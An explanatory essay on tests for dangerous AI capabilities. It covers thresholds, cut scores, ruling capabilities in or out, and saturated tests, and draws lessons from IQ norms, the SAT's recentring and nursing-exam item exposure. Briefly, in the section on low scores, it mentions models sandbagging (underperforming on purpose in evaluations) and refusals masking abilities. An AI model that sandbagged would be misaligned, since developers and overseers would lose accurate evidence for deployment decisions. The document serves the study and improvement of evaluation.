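# When to renorm, replace or retire tests for dangerous AI capabilities

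## What these tests are for and how a score gets its meaning

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm. These tests usually cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier models, run most of the tests, and government institutes and nonprofits run others. The results affect whether a company releases a model, to whom, and with what protections.

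Tests for dangerous AI capabilities quickly become less informative. Models improve until they answer nearly every question correctly, questions and answers leak into the training data for later models, and the experts whose scores served as the baseline start using AI tools themselves. Someone then has to decide whether to adjust the test, replace it or retire it, and how to interpret the old results. People who write intelligence tests and licensing exams have handled versions of these problems for decades. Their field is psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to apply the field's methods to AI.

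A model's skill can be impressive without being dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a dangerous capability as one that substantially eases a constraint on a particular actor, on a path that actor could plausibly take to a particular harmful outcome. A clear explanation of uranium enrichment is of almost no use to a lone amateur, who still has no centrifuges, but it may be much more useful to a state that already runs a civilian nuclear programme.

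### From a score to a safeguard

Several developers have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are abilities named in advance as calling for stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version in force since July 2026, has a table matching thresholds to safeguards. One row covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (an undergraduate science degree, for instance) to make or obtain catastrophic chemical or biological weapons and use them. For models at that level, Anthropic commits to automatic filters on dangerous exchanges, controls on who may bypass the filters, a continuing search for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and security against theft of the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. OpenAI will not deploy a model that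 reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development.

A threshold of this kind describes what people could do with a model. A test produces a number, so we need an argument to connect that number to the threshold. An invented case shows the steps.

Suppose a developer worries that its model could help a science graduate with no laboratory experience grow a dangerous virus. The virologists it consults think that novices fail mostly at troubleshooting, such as working out why a cell culture has died. So the developer writes 40 troubleshooting questions, or items, and gives them to virologists with doctorates, who average 24 right answers. This average is the human baseline. The developer then sets the cut score, the score that will count as crossing the threshold, at 20, somewhat below the experts' average to leave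 a margin. An early model scores 8. The developer concludes that troubleshooting is still an obstacle for novices, and releases the model with ordinary protections. The next model scores 21, so the developer adds filters for biology questions, vets the users who ask for exemptions and guards the model's files more closely. A third model scores 39.

Any step in that reasoning can be wrong. The virologists may have picked the wrong obstacle, written questions may miss what matters in lab work, and 20 may be the wrong threshold. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, calls this design a bottleneck assessment and counts setting the threshold among its hardest parts. The report suggests human expert level as a natural threshold for ruling out risk, and says this assumes that novices become dangerous only once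 the model brings them close to expert performance.

A developer who looks only at written protocols can reach a much more alarming conclusion than one who looks only at laboratory work. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial in which 153 people did laboratory work. Access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed the several stages.

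Developers do not always explain how they get from test scores to a conclusion about risk. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of published evaluations, uses OpenAI's biology tests of its o3 model as an example. The model did so well on one of the four tests that OpenAI called that test nearly saturated, and it matched or beat the human experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed the model just short of its High threshold, without explaining how the scores led to that conclusion or what result would have changed it.

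Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. There is good reason to leave the tests out of the policy, since naming them would tie the company to tests that soon become too easy for models. But leaving them out also lets a developer replace the test used for a threshold, or move the cut score, without changing the policy's text.

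### What a low score supports, and what a perfect one does

Evaluators rule out a capability when they use a test result to argue that the model lacks it, and rule it in when they use one to argue that the model has it. These two arguments need quite different evidence.

The early model that got 8 of 40 questions right may have been unable to troubleshoot a virus culture. Or it may have had the ability, but the test failed to draw it out because the model refused half the questions due to its safety training, had no search tool, was given a poor prompt, or underperformed on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. A malicious user may find a way past all of these obstacles. The low score therefore supports rule-out only if the developer tested the model near full strength, with the refusals removed and with the tools and prompting that a determined adversary would use. Evaluators call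 this elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping "low-refusal" versions of a model for testing, arguing that ordinary safety training masks abilities that even poorly resourced people could reach through jailbreaks or cheap further training.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, reports that refusals were lowering the scores on several biology tests. Anthropic therefore took those scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safeguards. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, but Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions. In an October 2024 entry in the log of its policy's history (Anthropic, 2026), the company also acknowledged that some earlier evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best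 of several answers.

A rule-out also becomes less reliable over time, because people keep finding better prompts and tools after a model's release. The Forum therefore advises developers to leave some margin for these improvements or to treat a result as valid for a limited time.

Testing a model at full strength is still not enough if the test has too few attempts. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a model lacks a capability as a statistical test of whether its true success rate lies below some safety limit, given k successes in n attempts. If a model tries 40 times to break into a well-defended computer and fails every time, its true success rate could still be as high as 7.2% at the usual 95% confidence, because a model with that rate would fail all 40 attempts in about one in twenty such tests. Lowering that upper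 limit to 1% takes 299 failures in a row. Even a 1% success rate would be enough for an attacker who can run the model thousands of times. When they applied their method to published evaluations, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

Trials with human participants raise the same difficulty. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that researchers who measure how much a model helps people do harm should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. On this view, a finding of "no significant difference" does not show safety. Researchers should decide beforehand on the smallest effect that would worry them, then show that the true effect is smaller. So the null result of the laboratory trial with 153 people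 is reassuring only to the extent that the trial could have detected a worrying effect.

Showing that a model has a dangerous capability takes less evidence than ruling it out. If the model does the dangerous thing once, and does it again when the evaluators repeat the attempt, then it can do it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that a reproduced harmful output settles whether the model can produce one, which no number of clean results can do. It adds that one success is little evidence of how often the model succeeds, and that a single harmful output in a long series of trials can even suggest a low rate, since a more dangerous model would have produced several.

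The third model scored 39 out of 40. If it had not seen the answers in training, the score is good evidence that it can troubleshoot virus cultures on paper, and the developer has its rule-in for that skill. But the score does not set an upper limit on the model's ability. The test has no harder questions, so a model slightly better than the virologists and a model far beyond any virologist would both score 39 or 40. A score at the ceiling can therefore never support a rule-out for a more demanding threshold, such as the design of new pathogens.

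METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, met this problem in June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, and could not get one (METR, 2026). It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But it had to base that judgement on the trend across earlier models, the mistakes it had seen the model make, and a little information from Anthropic.

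When a developer cannot rule out a capability, the cautious course is to act as if the model has it. OpenAI did this in August 2026 with Astra, then an unreleased model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that, after strong results over a few days of testing, the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent. It had not shown that Astra was at the Critical level, but it applied these safeguards because its tests could no longer rule that out.

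### Standing in a group, or meeting a fixed standard

In 1963 the psychologist Robert Glaser named two ways of interpreting a test score. A norm-referenced score shows where a test-taker stands in a group. An IQ of 100, for example, is defined as the middle of a reference sample, whose results are the test's norms. A criterion-referenced score shows how a test-taker did against a fixed standard, as in a driving test, which everyone could pass or everyone could fail.

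A danger threshold is criterion-referenced. A model that can guide a novice through making a weapon is over the threshold whatever its rank among current models, and every current model could be over it at once.

However, the wording and baselines of these thresholds still rely on norms. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model could stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The threshold for automated AI research depends on whether models could replace the company's own research staff, or whether progress has doubled relative to the pace without much help from AI. All of these are comparisons with groups of people at some date, and those groups change, so the comparisons age much as IQ norms do. Anthropic has noticed this problem in at least one place, a footnote to the weapons threshold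 that suggests comparing with a world that had access only to the best AI models of 2023.

The date of a human baseline can affect where the cut score belongs. Suppose the developer in the invented case tests its virologists again after two years, and with AI tools at hand they now average 33 instead of 24. If the cut score of 20 stood for the skill it takes to rescue a virus culture, it should stay at 20, because viruses have not become harder to grow and a higher cut score would loosen the standard. But if the developer wants to know what its model adds to the tools people already have, which is the comparison CSIS recommends, there is a case for moving the baseline as those tools improve. Both readings are defensible, but they lead to different cut scores, and a developer that does not say which it has chosen can switch between them as suits it. The Frontier Model Forum also lists participants'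 time, pay, expertise and access to outside resources among the conditions that shift a baseline's result.

Earlier models can also serve as the reference group. In what the Forum calls a relative capability assessment, a developer accepts a new model because it consistently scores below one already judged safe. This takes little work and is often sensible, but it carries forward any mistake in the earlier judgement. Anthropic used a similar comparison as a reason for caution with Mythos 5.1. It found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model had passed the lower of its two weapons thresholds. It noted that the model was generally more capable than predecessors it had already treated as past that threshold, so it applied the same protections.

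### What saturation does to the measurement

Saturation is the state in which top models score so near the ceiling that the test cannot tell them apart. Item response theory, a standard tool of psychometrics, puts a number on the damage. In its two-parameter form, the probability P that a test-taker answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, P is one half. The item's discrimination, a, is how steeply P rises as θ passes b. If an item's answer key is wrong, a may be near zero, and the item then barely distinguishes strong test-takers from weak ones.

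How much an item reveals about θ depends on how uncertain its outcome was. The measure is the item information:

I = a²P(1 − P)

A test's information is the sum of its items' information, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of that sum. In this example, the 40 virology questions all have a = 1 and the same difficulty. Real tests mix difficulties, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

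| Chance of a right answer on each item | Expected score out of 40 | Total information | Standard error of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 0.98 | 39.2 | 0.78 | 1.13 |

The same 40 questions give about a thirteenth as much information about a model scoring near the ceiling as about one scoring in the middle. If a model that gets 20 right improves by one unit of ability, its expected score rises to about 29. The same improvement raises the expected score of a model that gets 39.2 right to only 39.7, a difference a developer might well call noise.

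A perfect score gives no usable estimate of ability, only a lower bound. If a model answers 40 out of 40 questions correctly, we can say with 95% confidence that its ability is at least 2.55 units above the difficulty of the questions. The rule about ceilings follows from this, since a lower bound can support a rule-in but a rule-out needs an upper bound.

The developer would need about 510 questions of the same kind to measure the strong model as precisely as the test once measured the middling one. Forty questions that were 3.9 units harder would give the same precision, if anyone could write them and check the answers.

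A saturated test is still useful for some purposes. The developer originally wanted to know whether a model had passed 20, and a score of 39 shows that it has. The test is less reliable for comparing two strong models, or for arguing that a model falls short of some higher threshold.

### Renorming, replacing, retiring

There are three open ways to deal with a test that has stopped working, and a fourth thing that happens when a developer makes a change and leaves its readers to find out. In terms of the virology test:

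- To renorm is to keep the test's purpose but set its reference group or scale anew. The developer gives the 40 questions to a fresh group of virologists, says what tools they had, and publishes the new baseline beside the old one.
- To replace is to put a different test in the old one's place as evidence for the same claim. The developer drops the written questions and watches novices attempt a harmless virus culture in a real laboratory, with and without the model.
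- To retire is to stop using a test's result in decisions. The developer may go on reporting the 39 out of 40, but neither releases a model nor holds one back because of it.
- Silent recalibration is a change of items, scoring, baseline or threshold that readers do not hear about or cannot convert. The developer switches to a more lenient marking program, the score goes from 21 to 27, and both numbers appear on one chart as if the model had improved.

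The choice depends on what went wrong with the test. New norms don't help if the questions have leaked, a problem licensing boards know well, because the scores no longer reflect ability. They also don't help when scores are at the maximum, because the test then needs harder questions. A replacement can fix both problems, but its scores are on a new scale. The old cut score of 20 has no meaning on that scale until someone links the two tests through shared questions or test-takers.

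The words "or cannot convert" in the definition of silent recalibration matter because an announcement alone may not be enough. Anthropic announces changes to its thresholds on its policy page, which lists each version of the policy with a date and, for most, a marked-up copy of the changes. The May 2026 entry records a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and anyone can compare the old wording with the new. But to know whether a model that fell short of the old threshold would also fall short of the new one, readers need the developer to apply both wordings to the same model or publish enough of its evidence for someone else to do so.

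## Intelligence tests and the SAT: norms that age and scales that are reset

An IQ score compares a person's result with those of a reference group tested earlier. For the WAIS-5, the current edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the publisher tested a reference group of 2,020 Americans aged 16 to 90 between February 2023 and January 2024. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) reports that the sample closely matched the census in age, sex, ethnicity, education and region. To norm such a test, the publisher sets the average result in each age group at 100 and one standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread, at 15 points. A score of 70 is therefore two standard deviations below average. If results follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of people score lower.

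The norms stay fixed until the next edition, but the population changes. For most of the twentieth century, each generation answered more questions correctly than the one before. Old norms therefore compare today's test-takers with an earlier, lower-scoring group, which inflates their IQ scores. Psychologists call the rise in performance across generations the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, the political scientist who documented it.

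Flynn looked for studies in which the same people had taken two IQ tests normed at different times. If a group averages 100 on the newer test and 106 on one normed 20 years earlier, the population has gained about 6 points in those 20 years. In 1984 he published an analysis of 73 such studies, with 7,500 participants aged 2 to 48. White Americans had gained 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about 0.3 points a year, and the rate was much the same at every age. *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (Flynn, 1987) then reported gains of 5 to 25 points in a single generation. Some of the largest were on tests designed to depend little on culture.

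A 2014 meta-analysis by Lisa Trahan and colleagues pooled 285 studies that had given people two tests with different norms. The average gain was 2.31 points a decade. For the modern Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests, the ones psychologists mostly use for diagnosis, the gain was 2.93, very close to Flynn's figure.

### Uneven gains, and signs of a slowdown

An IQ combines results from several subtests, and scores on these have changed by different amounts over time. In *Digging In*, Trudel, Winter and Kaufman cite an earlier analysis of how scores on the Wechsler test for children changed between 1972 and 2002. Scores on Similarities, where a child explains what two things have in common, rose by 3.4 points a decade. Arithmetic scores rose by 0.2, and scores on Information, a test of general knowledge, did not rise. Changes to the test may explain part of this, since the publisher altered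 the style of some items and added teaching examples to others.

Flynn doubted that the gains in scores were simply gains in intelligence. In his lecture *Beyond the Flynn Effect*, he pointed out that a difference of about 18 points over two generations should be highly visible, but people do not find that they have to make allowances for their parents' limited intelligence. Other researchers suspect that people have just become more familiar with this kind of test. The norms go out of date under either explanation, but anyone who wants to interpret rising scores as rising ability first has to establish why scores rise, and psychologists have not settled that question after 40 years.

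The rise also seems to be slowing. When the WAIS-5 was new, its publisher gave it and the previous edition to 186 people aged 16 to 90, and gave it and the children's test to 98 sixteen-year-olds. The order varied so that practice would not always favour the same test. Winter and colleagues calculated a gain of only 1.2 points a decade in both groups from these results. They warn that the samples were small, that practice may still have affected the scores, and that the pandemic fell between the old norms and the new. The result does not extend to younger children.

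Adults did worse on some WAIS-5 subtests than the old norms predicted. Trudel and colleagues found that scores on Letter–Number Sequencing, a memory task, fell by 1.6 points a decade, while processing speed scores rose by 1.7. Researchers in several European countries have reported that overall scores levelled off or declined, although many of them used short tests or substitutes for IQ. In 2010, Pietschnig, Voracek and Formann had already described the pattern across nations and kinds of ability as "erratic" in *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise*.

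So nobody can calculate the error in a test's scores from the age of its norms alone, because the error doesn't grow at a universal rate. This matters mainly because schools, benefit offices and courts compare people's IQs with a cut score, rather than using IQ only to describe a population.

### What new norms did to diagnoses

Suppose a man scores 74 on a test whose norms are 20 years old. At 0.3 points a year, the old norms have inflated his score by 6 points, so his corrected score is 68. If the cut score for intellectual disability is 70, the correction alone moves him from above it to below it.

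Small shifts like this have large effects on how many people fall below a cutoff. If a whole population gains 6 points and the norms don't change, a score of 70 is 2.4 standard deviations below the true average instead of 2, and the share of people below it drops from about 2.3% to 0.8%. When a publisher issues new norms, the share nearly triples, returning to about 2.3%.

American schools went through such a jump in the 1990s. In a 2003 study, Tomoe Kanaya, Matthew Scullin and Stephen Ceci examined 8,944 special education assessments from nine school districts between 1989 and 1995. Schools often tested these children more than once, and a revised edition of the Wechsler children's test appeared in 1991, so some children took the old edition and then the new one, while others took the same edition twice. According to Science News' *IQ Yo-Yo*, children near the cutoff lost an average of nearly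 6 points when they moved to the new norms. Among children who switched editions, the proportion who scored just below 70 and were recommended for special education tripled. Children who repeated the same edition showed no such effect, which makes it unlikely that the children's abilities had declined.

The number of students nationwide receiving services for intellectual disability had been falling for 12 years, and it began to rise shortly after the 1991 edition was introduced. School policy and the stigma of the label, among other things, also influence placements, so the timing alone would not prove much, but together with the retesting results it suggests that ageing norms caused some of the earlier decline. Scullin told Science News that for several years after a revision, two children of the same ability in the same classroom could get different diagnoses because they had taken different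 tests.

The publisher announced the new edition, and psychologists knew it was harder. But the cutoff score stayed at 70, so the recalibration was effectively silent for parents and school boards. Looking at the annual counts, they would have had no way to tell whether the children or the norms had changed.

### Correcting scores in death penalty cases

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disability. It largely left the states to define the condition. Alabama, for example, requires an IQ of 70 or below, significant deficits in everyday functioning, and onset before age 18. Defence lawyers soon began to argue that courts should lower their clients' IQ scores because the tests had old norms.

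The best argument for correcting the score is that the cutoff of 70 is meant to compare a person with the general population. Clinicians define the intellectual part of the disability as a score about two standard deviations below that population's average. Norms that are 20 years old compare the defendant with a different population, so the score does not measure what the definition requires. Without a correction, a defendant's life also depends on which edition of the test the psychologist happened to have. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities recommends subtracting 0.3 points for each year since the publisher collected the norms, and the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists the Flynn effect among the factors to consider. Cecil Reynolds and others wrote in a 2010 paper, which Winter and colleagues quote, that it is wrong to use anything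 but the most accurate estimate.

The best case against accepts that norms age, and attacks the subtraction. The figure of 0.3 is an average over large groups, and the gain may be quite different for people near the cut. Winter and colleagues describe a study of more than 10,000 adolescents in which scores rose by about 3.5 points a decade among those with IQs above 130 but fell by 4.9 among those with IQs under 70. If that held for defendants, the correction would go in the wrong direction. The study used a single nonverbal test, and Kanaya, Scullin and Ceci found the opposite among low-scoring children, so it hardly settles the matter. But it does show that a uniform rate is an assumption. And in the example of the man who scored 74, the choice of rate decides the outcome:

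| Source of the rate | Points per decade | 74 on 20-year-old norms becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Professional guideline | 3.0 | 68.0 |
| Trahan and colleagues, all tests | 2.31 | 69.4 |
| Winter and colleagues, WAIS-5 | 1.2 | 71.6 |

Any rate below 2 points a decade leaves him above 70. An opponent of correction can also argue that it is better to retest the defendant on current norms. Retesting measures his present ability, but it cannot replace a test he took at school, and courts need such old scores because the disability must have begun in childhood.

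The case for making some correction seems stronger than the case for making none, since the usual direction of the error in a score on old norms is known. The fixed rate of 0.3 is harder to defend. An expert could instead use the difference that researchers measured between the edition the defendant took and its successor. The new figure of 1.2 would then have little bearing on a test from the 1990s, when the norms were ageing faster.

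The Supreme Court has never decided whether courts must correct for old norms, but it has ruled on a different error. *Hall v. Florida* (2014) held that a state may not treat a score slightly above 70 as final without allowing for the test's standard error of measurement, which reflects how much a person's score would vary randomly from one sitting to another. *Moore v. Texas* (2017) applied the same rule to a score of 74, which had a range of 69 to 79 after allowing for that error. So even without a correction for old norms, a score of 74 could not by itself end the case of the man in our example. But allowing for random error does not correct for old norms, because random error can raise or lower a score, while old norms have mostly raised scores.

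The US Supreme Court took *Hamm v. Smith* to decide how courts should weigh several intelligence test scores from one person, but dismissed the case in May 2026 without a ruling. Joseph Smith, on death row in Alabama, had borderline scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on five tests. A federal trial judge considered them together with evidence about his daily life and found him intellectually disabled. PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability* reports that the justices voted 5–4 to dismiss. The dismissal leaves the decision in Smith's favour in place and gives lower courts no new rule about multiple scores or norms.

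Lower courts have disagreed about whether to apply the correction. Winter and colleagues overstate the agreement when they write that federal and state courts have typically applied it. Kentucky's highest court refused in 2005, holding that judges could not adjust the cutoff of 70 that the legislature had written into the statute. The federal appeals court that covers Alabama held in 2016 that trial judges may apply the correction but need not. A defendant's chances therefore still depend partly on where he was tried and which test he took.

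### The SAT's new scale

The norms of the SAT, the American college admissions test, went out of date in the other direction, because average scores fell in the 1960s and 1970s while IQ scores were climbing. The test reports verbal and mathematics scores from 200 to 800, and for half a century 500 represented the average score of about 10,000 students who took it in 1941. Most of them were applying to selective colleges in the eastern states. By 1990 far more people went to college, and the averages were 422 for verbal and 475 for mathematics.

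The College Board, which owns the SAT, announced in June 1994 that it would reset the scale, which it called recentring. Education Week (1994) reported the College Board's reasons. Many families believed that anyone who scored below 500 was a below-average student. A student with 450 in both subjects was above the verbal average and below the mathematics average, but many families believed that such a student was equally good at both.

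The scale also had a technical fault at the top. According to Dorans (2002), in *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions*, a perfect verbal test often came out at only 760 or 770. The College Board's policy was to give every perfect test 800, so the scores just below had to be spread out to fill the gap, and omitting one of 85 questions might lower a student's score by 30 or 40 points. Dorans worked on the recentring as a statistician at the Educational Testing Service, which carried it out, and he defends the change as well as describing it.

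The new reference group was 1,052,000 students who graduated in 1990. Statisticians fitted the students' results to a bell curve with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 110 in each subject, then worked out which new score matched each old one. From April 1995, students received scores on the new scale, and the questions were no easier than before.

| Share of the 1990 group at or above | Verbal, old → new | Mathematics, old → new |
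|---|---|---|
| 5% | 620 → 680 | 690 → 680 |
| 10% | 570 → 640 | 650 → 640 |
| 25% | 500 → 570 | 560 → 570 |
| 50% | 420 → 500 | 470 → 500 |
| 75% | 340 → 420 | 380 → 430 |
| 90% | 280 → 360 | 310 → 360 |

The conversion preserved students' rank order, though rounding might create or break a tie. A college that had required a verbal score of 500 could switch to the new equivalent, 570, and admit the same students. The College Board also promised equivalence tables so that researchers could continue their records of past averages.

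The distances between scores were less stable. Nearly all verbal scores rose by 70 or 80 points, so the gaps between students barely changed. Mathematics scores moved by varying amounts, and the average difference between male and female students shrank from 43 points to 38, although neither group's ability had changed. Comparisons between the two subjects changed even more. On the old scale, both men and women averaged higher scores in mathematics than in verbal, but on the new one women averaged slightly higher in verbal.

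Critics thought recentring hid a real weakness in students' verbal skills. *SAT Recentering Defines Down Success* (1995), a column in Dartmouth College's student newspaper, The Dartmouth, argued that it "artificially erases" the gap between verbal and mathematics scores, which should warn students to work on their verbal skills. It also argued that the change would make it harder to compare generations, even with conversion charts, and would leave fewer scores to separate above-average students.

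The complaint about the gap is partly right. The old scores could not show that students read worse than they calculated, because the two subjects had separate scales with no common unit. They did show that verbal results had fallen further than mathematics results relative to the students of the early 1940s. That information is still in the tables, but someone who sees only new scores will not know to look for it. The complaint about high scores is weaker. The top 10% of verbal scores used to range from 570 to 800 and now ranged from 640 to 800, but part of the old spread came from the artificial stretching near the top.

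The most useful objection may have come from some of Dorans's colleagues, who held that when the meaning of a score changes, the numbers should change too, so that nobody can confuse the scales. The College Board wanted to keep its familiar 200 to 800 scale. As a compromise, it printed an "R" beside recentred scores and ran a large information campaign, then dropped the letter in 2001. Since then, a verbal 500 from 1990, which put a student in the top quarter, has looked the same as a verbal 500 from 2002, which was about average.

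### What carries over to AI tests

The College Board could publish conversion tables for the SAT because it had changed only the scale, so it could express the results of a million students on both the old scale and the new one. When the questions change as well, as they usually do in AI testing, arithmetic is not enough, and the same test-takers have to attempt both versions. IQ publishers do this with a few hundred volunteers, who may improve with practice between sittings. AI developers can avoid that problem by running last year's model on both versions in separate sessions, so that nothing carries over from one to the other. If a developer changes a test without doing this, and keeps the test's name and percentage scale, its readers have no equivalent of the College Board's tables for converting between old and new scores.

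Recentring is a poor model for dangerous capability tests because it hides changes in the average score. Until 1939 the College Board set the SAT average to 500 at every sitting, so scores from different years could not be compared. In the 1940s it began linking each new edition to a fixed scale through questions shared with earlier editions. The fixed scale showed the average verbal score falling from about 475 in the early 1960s to about 425 in 1980, whereas annual recentring would have reset it to 500 every year.

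Rescaling would hide growth in dangerous capabilities in the same way. On the invented 40-question virology test, three successive models scored 8, 21 and 39. If the developer rescaled the results each year so that the average leading model scored 100, all three might score about 100. The scale would still show how each model compared with its rivals, but a reader could not tell that the first model was of little use to a novice with a dying cell culture and that the third outscored the virologists.

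A court can reasonably correct a score for old norms because the legal standard depends on how a defendant compares with other people. A weapons threshold, by contrast, does not depend on how a model ranks among other models. Dorans similarly recommends recentring for broad admissions tests but says it does not suit certification exams, whose scores have to refer to performance on the job.

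## Licensing exams: leaked questions, drifting difficulty and a fixed pass mark

Licensing exams are closer to dangerous capability tests than IQ tests or the SAT are, because they ask whether someone has reached a fixed level of competence. In the United States, nurses must pass the NCLEX-RN to work as registered nurses, and candidates took it about 328,000 times in 2025. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which owns the exam, has to keep the meaning of a pass the same from year to year while nursing changes and some candidates share questions with others.

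The exam was norm-referenced until 1982. According to NCSBN's *2025 NCLEX Examination Statistics* (2026), the council then switched to a fixed standard and adopted the Rasch model, a simpler form of the item response model in which every question has the same discrimination. A candidate whose ability is one logit (the model's unit) above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering it correctly.

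### How an adaptive exam picks its questions

Since 1994 the NCLEX has been a computerised adaptive test that gives each candidate a different set of questions from a large item pool. After every answer, the computer re-estimates the candidate's ability, chooses the next content area according to the exam plan, and looks there for a question the candidate has about a 50% chance of getting right, since such questions are the most informative.

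The exam has between 85 and 150 questions, and normally stops once the computer has determined with 95% confidence whether the candidate is above or below the pass mark. In 2025 about a fifth of first-time, US-educated candidates reached the maximum length. For these candidates, the computer drops the 95% requirement and passes anyone whose final estimate is at or above the mark. An evaluator who used this rule for a dangerous capability would clear any model whose estimate fell just below the threshold, even if the margin of error was large.

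### Why the best questions wear out

Without exposure control, an adaptive algorithm uses some questions far too often. Assessment Systems' *What is the Sympson-Hetter Item Exposure Control?* calls it a greedy algorithm because it always takes the best available question. Candidates start with similar ability estimates, so they would all get much the same opening questions. If a few candidates remember those questions and post them online, later candidates can prepare the answers.

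Boards that set paper exams limit how often they reuse a version and how often a candidate may retake it. *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* (1993) explains that adaptive exams need further controls because their question pools are expensive to write and candidates may sit the exam on any day of the year. One early remedy was to choose among the four best questions at each point, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security* finds that this still overexposes the questions the algorithm chooses most often, because it applies the same odds to every question.

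Sympson and Hetter proposed a better method in 1985. It gives each question its own probability of use, which the exam board works out by simulation before the exam goes live:

1. The board sets a maximum exposure rate, for example 20% of exams.
2. It simulates thousands of exams, with abilities spread as it expects real candidates' abilities to be, and counts how often the algorithm selects each question.
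3. If the algorithm selects a question in 60% of the simulated exams, the board gives it a probability of one third, because a third of 60% is 20%. A question that the algorithm selects in fewer than 20% of exams keeps a probability of 1.
4. The board repeats the simulation with these probabilities. Holding back the popular questions makes the algorithm select others more often, so the board adjusts the values until no question goes much above 20%.
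5. In the real exam, whenever the algorithm selects a question, the computer draws a random number to decide whether to use it. If not, it sets the question aside for that candidate and goes to the next best.

The repeated simulation can be slow, and *Improving Item‐Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing* points out that it may never bring every question under the limit. The method also reduces precision somewhat. Under the Rasch model, a question one logit too hard gives about a fifth less information than a perfectly matched one, so the exam has to be slightly longer to compensate. The 20% figure is an average over all candidates, so those near the pass mark, who have most to gain from a leak, may still see the same question much more often.

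Capping the rate at which a question appears doesn't limit the total number of people who see it either. A question used in 20% of 328,000 exams would reach more than 65,000 people in a year. Boards therefore rotate their pools, resting some questions and bringing in others. NCSBN (2026) describes deploying pools quarterly and using simulated exams to check that a new pool produces exams comparable to earlier ones. Candidates may take the NCLEX up to eight times a year, and according to NCSBN's *NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026), the computer excludes any question a repeat candidate has already seen.

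Rotation needs a steady supply of new questions of known difficulty. NCSBN gets them by mixing unscored trial questions into the real exam. The shortest exam has 85 questions, of which 70 count. In 2025 NCSBN tried out 2,502 new questions for registered nurses this way, each on an average of about 900 candidates, and its statistical checks flagged 217 of them. People who write AI tests could likewise add unscored tasks to the current test, so that they know how hard the replacements are before they need them.

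### When an old question gets easier

A question can become easier over time for candidates of the same ability, which psychometricians call item drift. Drift matters most for anchor questions, which appear in both the old and new versions of an exam so that the board can put results from both on one scale.

Suppose a board links this year's exam to last year's through ten anchor questions, one of which has a difficulty of 1.0. Someone posts that question online, and when the board re-estimates its difficulty from this year's answers, it gets 0.2. For candidates with an ability of 0.5, the average chance of a right answer has risen from 38% to 57%. Those who never saw the leak still have a 38% chance. The average would reach 57% if slightly under a third of these candidates had memorised the answer.

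If the computer keeps scoring the question as though its difficulty were 1.0, it gives too much credit for a right answer. One such question in a 70-question exam raises the average estimate for these candidates by only about 0.01. But if 20 of the 70 questions had leaked in the same way, and the other 50 had difficulties of 0.5, the average estimate would rise from 0.5 to about 0.73. With a pass mark of 0.6, a typical candidate at this level would pass instead of failing.

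Keeping the leaked anchor in the link does a different kind of damage by shifting the scale for everyone. If this year's candidates were better than last year's, all ten anchors would look easier by about the same amount, so the board treats the average change in the anchors as the improvement in the candidates. The leaked question's apparent difficulty fell by 0.8 logits, which adds 0.08 to the average across ten anchors. The board therefore overestimates the ability of every candidate, including those who never saw the leak, by 0.08 logits, and the unchanged pass mark becomes that much easier to reach.

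This is a large error by the standards of nursing exams. NCSBN raised the NCLEX-RN pass mark by 0.07 logits in 1998, 2004 and 2007, and one leaked anchor in ten would have cancelled any one of those increases. If the board links next year's exam to this year's, it carries the error forward, and further leaks add to it.

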